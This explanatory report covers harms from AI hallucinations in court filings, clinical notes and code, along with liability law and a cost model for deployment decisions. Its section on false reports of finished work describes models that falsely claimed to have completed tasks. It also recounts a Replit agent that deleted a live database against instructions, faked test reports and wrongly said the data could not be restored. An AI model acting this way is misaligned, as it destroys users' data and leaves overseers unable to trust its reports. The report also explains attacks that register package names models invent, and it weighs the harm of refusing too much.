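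One run of the checker caught only 36–41% of the hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71–80%. A doctor blindly reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, and the doctor's judgments implied that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. This rate is low despite the missed hallucinations because most of the claims were true to begin with. Rewriting introduced 35% of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers.

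All these checkers treat the source as correct. If the search returns the notice clause from another supplier's contract, an answer that matches that clause can pass the check even though it gives the wrong notice period for Dunmore.

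## Harm from false statements in law, medicine and software

If the chatbot says that Dunmore requires 30 days' notice and nobody opens the amendment, the company may send its notice a month late and keep paying for a contract it no longer wants. A false statement does harm when a person relies on it or a program acts on it, so the damage depends on the checks made before then as well as on the model. Courts have the best records of how those checks fail, because judges usually explain in writing who made the error, who found it and who has to pay.

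### Invented cases in court

The best-known early case is Mata v. Avianca, from 2023. Two lawyers for an injured passenger used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers filed what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

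Three years later, lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi lawsuit made the same mistake. Tom Withers, himself a lawyer, was suing the City of Aberdeen over legal fees. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock listed six nonexistent cases, four from the city's briefs and two from Withers's. They got through in the same way on each side:

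1. An AI tool supplied the citations.
2. An out-of-state lawyer put them in a brief without looking them up.
3. A local lawyer signed the brief without reviewing it. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law.
4. The other side's lawyers did not raise the problem.
5. The court looked for the cases and could not find them.

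*A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) recounts that the city's drafter, Kathryn Williams, was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify every citation. According to News From The States, Aycock found that Williams also knew the software was not designed to produce Mississippi case law. Withers's drafter, Kathleen Wilson, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after the hearing, Wilson filed two more documents with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

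Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers in June 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. She also fined the two drafters and barred them from her court for two years. The clients had done nothing wrong but lost their lawyers and their March trial date.

Courts are sometimes more lenient with a lawyer who only signs the brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

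In a New York case, the client lost outright. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many businesses that a toy company was suing over trademarks. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a June 2025 brief in which Feldman cited at least 13 nonexistent cases, along with eight real ones that did not contain the words he quoted. A lawyer for another defendant found the errors and gave Feldman time to withdraw the brief, but Feldman asked him to check the new draft instead.

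When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman's answer included a quotation that he attributed to the Mata decision but that came from a 2023 article about the case. In August he filed another brief with a false citation, this time for Himmelstein v. Comcast. The volume and page numbers led to a criminal appeal and a dispute over the legal definition of a pet store. Several earlier filings, including his own, had already cited the Himmelstein decision he meant.

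In February 2026, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against Affable because its lawyer, Feldman, had repeatedly submitted filings containing AI hallucinations. The company lost without a ruling on its arguments. Its remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. They had first tried to collect from him directly and got what the judge called the "runaround".

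Judges can make these errors as well. On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated an injunction against a Mississippi law on diversity programs and sent the case to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that orders by the original judge, Henry Wingate, had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. Wingate had told a US senator in 2025 that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft one of the orders. A court order takes effect as soon as the judge signs it, whereas a judge can still reject a lawyer's brief that cites an invented case.

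### Real cases, false descriptions

Anyone can catch an invented case by searching for it. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a free tool for this, with a version for developers that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. But Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool cannot check whether a real case supports the argument, which somebody has to do by reading the case.

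In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case, such an error survived a correction. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage a company usually share its financial interests. That decision is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea. Rollo's side insisted that the cases "are real", but this did not address the false descriptions.

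According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool he used. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the cases himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs still won the underlying dispute.

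Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch these errors. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted a source, misstated its holding or relied on law from the wrong jurisdiction. The opposing lawyers flagged one of them, a quotation that was not in the cited opinion. They may have noticed others and decided not to mention them.

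Legal research tools that use retrieval also make false statements. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), put the tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%. The tests date from 2024, so current tools may do better. Retrieval should make invented cases rarer, but a model can still misread a real one.

### What a count of court cases measures

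Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The figure includes only detected cases. An invented citation normally enters the database only after someone notices it, a court finds or implies that a party relied on it and gives it more than a passing mention, and Charlotin learns of the decision. A case that settles before anyone checks the briefs never appears. US courts are also overrepresented because their records are easier to search.

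The count cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If the number of such filings tripled while the share with invented citations fell by half, the count would rise by 50% even though the filings were more reliable overall.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small "all things considered". His explanation for the fall is plausible, since lawyers have not stopped using AI. But the number would also fall if errors were shifting from invented cases to misdescriptions of real ones, which courts are less likely to catch.

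Researchers can check scientific papers more systematically, because they can look up every reference instead of waiting for a complaint. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint moderators had caught only a fraction of them. The audit looked only for works that don't exist, so it would miss a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

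### Fabricated and missing facts in medicine

Hospitals rarely publish their mistakes the way courts publish sanctions, so much of the medical evidence comes from experiments. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Doctors compared 450 notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

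| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Share | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omitted fact | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. On average, there was one major fabrication for every five or six notes and one major omission for every one or two. These averages combine 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, and the better versions produced far fewer major errors. The team works for a company that sells note-writing software, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is manageable.

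The doctor who signs the note makes the final check. Just after the consultation, that doctor may remember that the patient mentioned an allergy. A colleague who opens the record a month later has only the note, and cannot tell from it that the allergy was left out.

Error rates also say little about danger. Suppose two chatbots each give five false answers in 100. One gets the approval dates of medicines wrong, and the other tells patients to double their dose of a blood thinner. A standard benchmark would give them the same score. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a score based on what could happen if a patient acted on the answer:

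risk score = sum of the weights of the risky phrases / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

Risky phrases include instructions to start or stop a medicine, warnings against taking one, and advice to seek or avoid emergency care. Doshi set the weights by hand and gave higher ones to more dangerous phrases, such as those discouraging a patient from seeing a doctor. Dividing by a figure based on the answer's length keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more words.

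Doshi tried this on 200 synthetic questions, such as whether someone with a blood pressure of 170/100 should take extra medication. The table shows how many answers contained each type of phrase.

| Model | Treatment instruction | Warning against a treatment or action | Urgency of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 31.0% | 3.0% | 33.5% |

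The three models expose patients to different kinds of risk. But Doshi did not check whether any answer was correct, so the experiment does not compare models with equal error rates. "Go to the emergency room" adds to the score even when it is the right advice, while a bland answer that misses a heart attack could score zero. The models are also small and years old. The argument for weighing errors by their consequences is sound, but this score is too crude to help a hospital choose the safer model.

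Doshi's reference list contains an error of the kind that courts find hard to catch. One entry has almost the same title as the study of clinical notes, but it names different authors, a different journal and the year 2023. It's unclear how this happened. A reader who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not check the other details.

When patients use a chatbot directly, there may be no professional to check its answers. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

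The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. The chatbot may therefore have given him an answer that was true but dangerous for someone planning a meal, and a test of factual accuracy could easily miss that danger.

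### Invented software packages

Programmers build most software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published in online registries. When a model writes a program, it often names the packages the program needs, and some of those names are hallucinations. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, and for open models the figure was at least 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

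Inventing the name of a software package usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error message. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name on the main public registries. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds without that error message and puts the attacker's code on the programmer's computer.

The attack requires guessing which package names a model will invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could collect likely names by asking the model common programming questions. Asking again and comparing the answers would also miss these repeated names, as it misses learned misconceptions.

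People do install software packages whose names language models have made up. In an experiment reported in 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty, harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models had repeatedly made up. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though nobody can tell how many came from a model's advice. Alibaba's public instructions for one of its projects included the command to install it.

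The models in Spracklen and colleagues' study are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. But a coding agent can choose, install and run a package within seconds, and the user may never see its name.

### False reports of finished work

An agent can also make false statements about its own work. If a test fails and the agent reports that all tests passed, the report is a faithfulness error, because the test result is in the agent's context window.

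In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as missing network access, and checked whether they admitted it. Its older model o3 behaved deceptively in 47.4% of cases, and GPT-5 in 16.5%. "Deceptive" is OpenAI's term, and a false report alone does not prove that a model lied. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke false reports, but it also checked a large sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations. There, the rates of deceptive responses were 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

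In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had instructed it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin said it had also generated fake data and false reports of test results. The agent's output then stated that the database could not be restored. If Lemkin had believed this, he would have given up on the data, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

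Lemkin read the agent's message and tested its claim, but an automated system may have no one to do this. Suppose a program releases new software whenever an agent reports that the tests passed. If the report is false, the program sends broken code to customers, and a customer may be the first to notice. If the program instead runs the tests itself and ignores the agent's report, a false report does no damage. Replit's agent could delete the database because nothing outside the model prevented it, much like the email agent that started deleting messages after compaction removed its instruction to wait.

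### Whether people notice

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output, but people are not very good at it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six patient cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

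This experiment was small and used written cases, so the doctors had no patient who might contradict the advice. Still, they were working in their own field and had more training in AI than most users get.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

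A tool that is usually right can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI help. Recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those given a worse one. That system was not a chatbot, so the result may not carry over exactly, but the incentive to put in less effort is the same. Wilson, the lawyer who said she had never heard of hallucinated cases, had been using her AI tool for about six months.

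Suppose a legal tool gets one citation in 100 wrong, independently, and each brief has 20 citations. About 18% of briefs will contain at least one error. A lawyer who checks one citation per brief would take 100 briefs, on average, to find a mistake, and the long run of correct citations before it would give the lawyer reason to stop checking. By then, about 18 of those briefs would have gone to court with an error in them.

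## Deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a task

Whether that lawyer should check one citation per brief or all 20 depends on how often the tool is wrong, how likely a check is to find the error, how much harm a missed error does, and how much time and money checking takes. A company or hospital can use the same four factors to decide whether to use a model at all.

### The calculation

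The expected cost of each answer is

cost = e × (1 − c) × H + K

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the chance that a check catches a wrong answer, H is the average harm from a wrong answer that the check misses, and K is the cost of checking one answer. This adds a check and its cost to the L/(1 + L) rule for when a model should answer.

Suppose a marketing team uses a model to brainstorm campaign ideas, a hospital ward uses the same model to work out drug doses, and the model is wrong 5% of the time in both places.

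| | Brainstorming aid | Drug-dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching an error c | 80% | 90% |
| Harm from a missed error H | $2 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a check K | $0.10 | $5 |
| Expected cost per answer | $0.12 | $105 |
| Value of the time saved | $1 | $10 |

The brainstorming aid is clearly worth using, because a bad idea wastes only a few minutes and the team was going to sort through the ideas anyway. The dose assistant costs $105 per answer and saves $10, even though the ward's check is better than the marketing team's. It would break even only if its error rate fell to 0.25% or the check caught 99.5% of errors. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.25% would take about 1,200 realistic test questions with no mistakes.

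Nurses who work out doses without the model make mistakes too. If they were wrong 1% of the time and their work were checked the same way, each dose would cost $25. The assistant would cost the same at an error rate of 1.5%, because the $10 of saved time would offset the cost of the extra errors. But the hospital would gain the time while its patients bore the extra errors, so it could reasonably require an error rate no higher than the nurses' 1%.

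Averaging harm across errors can also hide the dangerous ones, which Doshi wants medical evaluations to weight more heavily. Suppose 45 of the assistant's 50 errors per 1,000 answers are small rounding mistakes that cause $10 of harm each, and 5 are tenfold overdoses that cause $200,000 each. A new version that removes 40 of the rounding mistakes cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, but reduces total harm by only 0.04%.

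The time it takes to check a model's output can be enough to decide whether to use it for a task. If a nurse has to redo the whole calculation to check a dose, the model saves no time, however accurate it is.

### When a task has many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of 100-step tasks if its errors are independent. Raising that to 90% takes a reliability of 99.9% per step. The result changes a lot under other assumptions:

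| Assumption for a 100-step task | Chance that every step ends up right |
|---|---|
| 99% per step, no recovery | 37% |
| A check catches half the errors, and the agent retries once | 60% |
| A check catches 90% of the errors, and the agent retries once | 90% |
| Half the tasks are easy (99.9% per step) and half are hard (98.1%) | 53% |
| Reliability falls steadily from 99% to 97% | 13% |

If an agent's work is checked and it can retry, a step succeeds when the first attempt is right, or when the check catches an error and the retry works. At 99% reliability per attempt and a 90% catch rate, the success rate per step is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 99.89%. This assumes that the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which isn't true when the agent repeats a learned misconception.

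Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. In the fourth row, the average reliability per step is still 99%, but most of the errors fall in the hard tasks. About 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones succeed, which averages to 53%. With this kind of correlation, more tasks finish without any error, but each failed task contains more errors. It also helps a deployer who can recognize the hard tasks in advance and give them to a person.

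Correlation between mistakes is harmful when one makes the next more likely, because a small slip can then ruin the rest of the work. The last row shows a related problem, which is that the older models Mittal tested became less reliable over the course of a long task. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, completed 87% of 8-step tool-use tasks. At the same reliability per step, it should have completed about 76% of 16-step tasks, but it completed 13%. Deployers therefore can't safely use short tests to predict how a model will perform on long tasks.

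### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Questions on subjects the model handles badly | Errors on the subjects that remain |
| Required sources | Claims with no source behind them | Real sources that are outdated or don't support the claim |
| Checks by software | Errors that a rule can define, such as a failed test or a dose above the limit | Wrong values that look normal |
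| Human review | Errors that an expert recognizes or looks up | Omissions, convincing errors, and whatever a hurried reviewer skips |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes that someone notices later | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Actions the user didn't want | Mistakes the user shares or approves out of habit |
| Tests at the input lengths used in practice | Accuracy that drops on long documents or sessions | Rare errors and kinds of input missing from the test |

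On the ward, a software limit would stop a tenfold overdose, but it would allow a dose meant for an 80-kilogram patient when the patient weighs 60. A nurse with the chart open could catch that error. Neither check would help if the chart left out the patient's kidney disease.

Two checks together often catch fewer errors than their separate miss rates suggest, because both can miss the same errors. If the software misses 10% of errors and the nurse misses 20%, only 2% get past both when their mistakes are independent. If the nurse misses every error that the software misses, 10% get past both and the nurse's check adds nothing. With the earlier figures, the expected harm per answer is $20 in the first case and $100 in the second. The same problem arises when one language model checks another that has learned the same misconceptions.

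Simple checks are still useful because some failures are easy to detect. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the agent wrote output at least once that the software could not read as a valid action. A program can detect this immediately and have the agent try again, instead of letting the task fail 20 steps later.

For agents, making an action reversible is usually better than asking for confirmation, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. For example, an email program can move messages to a trash folder for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Some actions can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster or a drug injection, so the agent should need confirmation before taking them. The request should come from software outside the model and state what will happen, such as "Permanently delete 212 emails". A user who sees "Continue?" 50 times a day will stop reading it.

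A deployer who does not test a model at realistic input lengths may use the wrong error rate, e, in the calculation, though such testing does not prevent errors in use. GLM 4.6, for example, lost more than half its accuracy on document questions when the input grew from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens. A hospital that tests its assistant only on one-page charts learns little about how it handles a 300-page patient record.

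### Accuracy in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle, and to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a percentage. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A hospital could use a declared accuracy of 95% as a starting point for the error rate, e, but it would still have to estimate how many errors its staff catch and how much harm the others do.

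The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems, August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until December 2, 2027, and AI that is part of a regulated product has until August 2, 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a dose assistant would probably fall under the later date. A brainstorming aid would normally not be high-risk.

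The accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy: Regulating Hallucination Risks in Generative AI in the EU and US* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reports that Sweden's data protection authority treats this principle as a tool against hallucination, with measures such as retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. The paper also describes a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb has taken up such complaints.

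The principle is hard to apply to a language model, because an invented story may not exist as a record that anyone can correct. It also covers only data about people, so it would not normally apply to a wrong notice period in a supplier contract.

### Liability for what a chatbot says

Ordinary liability law covers some of these gaps. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

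Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

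The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result under unfair competition law, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had falsely told a user that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which never made that claim. The court still attributed the statements to the company, because the company ran the chatbot and could control how it communicated.

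As evidence of that control, the court pointed to how easily the company had fixed the problem. It had added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in answers. But the filter would presumably also block true answers, since the website had advertised that some of the company's current or former doctors held specialist titles. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

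Two weeks later a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against Google over an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. The summary had confused two publishing companies with unrelated businesses and associated them with subscription scams, though none of the linked pages did so. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement's author is not excused just because readers can check it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link, and that Google could compare a summary with its sources itself. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

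The Munich judges also explained that the GDPR did not help the publishers because it protects only natural persons, and that the AI Act at most let them complain to a market regulator.

German rulings on liability for AI output conflict. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, counts four since September 2025 that point towards liability and calls this convergence, which is too strong. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a Berlin decision of June 1, 2026 that went the other way. The court held that users understand AI search summaries as digests of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation, which may explain part of the difference. The position is clearer when a company's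 chatbot misdescribes the company's own services, as in Hamm and in Moffatt's case.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US ruling as of June. It notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability. In July, a US court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not establish that Google is liable.

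Liability affects the decision to deploy a model because without it, a company may count only the harm it suffers itself. For example, a chatbot's false promise of a refund costs an airline nothing if the airline never has to pay.

### Safety problem or capability gap

People disagree about whether hallucination and poor use of long inputs are safety problems or capability gaps that progress will close. Good evidence supports the capability view, including the steep rise in AA-Omniscience scores since late 2025 and the newer coding models that work through frequent compaction without measurable loss. If these improvements continue, elaborate safeguards may soon cost more than the errors they prevent.

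A model can learn more facts without becoming more likely to say so when it lacks an answer, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1. No model, however capable, can recall a private contract it has never seen. People also give better models longer and riskier tasks, so a lower error rate per step may not mean fewer failures.

Li, Yi and Chen add that accuracy can create risk, because a system that seems more authoritative encourages people to rely on it uncritically. They call this the accuracy paradox. Suppose the dose assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and nurses who rarely see a mistake now catch 40% of errors instead of 90%. Wrong doses reaching patients then rise from 5 to 6 per 1,000. The improvement helps patients only if nurses still catch more than half of the errors.

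Li, Yi and Chen argue for this effect conceptually but do not measure it. Studies of overreliance, such as the one in which recruiters made less effort with a better AI, suggest that the effect is real but don't show that it is usually large enough to cancel a fivefold drop in errors. The three also say they are not against improving accuracy. Their argument is a reason to measure missed errors after each upgrade, for example by slipping known mistakes into the work reviewers see.

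Safeguards that make a model refuse more often can also cause harm. In one of Doshi's test questions, a patient who missed yesterday's dose of the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do. A model that guesses might tell the patient to take a double dose, but if the model refuses to answer, the patient has to guess. If 60 of 1,000 such patients would do something harmful without an answer and 20 would after getting one, refusing all of them would lead to 40 more patients doing something harmful than answering would. Grünecker raises a related legal concern that broad liability could push companies into overly restrictive moderation.

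This harm is harder to see than the harm from false answers. A court can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case, but nobody records the patients who went without useful advice. A deployer that counts only false statements will tend to set its thresholds too high. For the warfarin question, the model could avoid both guessing and refusing by quoting the missed-dose instructions from the medicine's official leaflet and giving a pharmacist's number.
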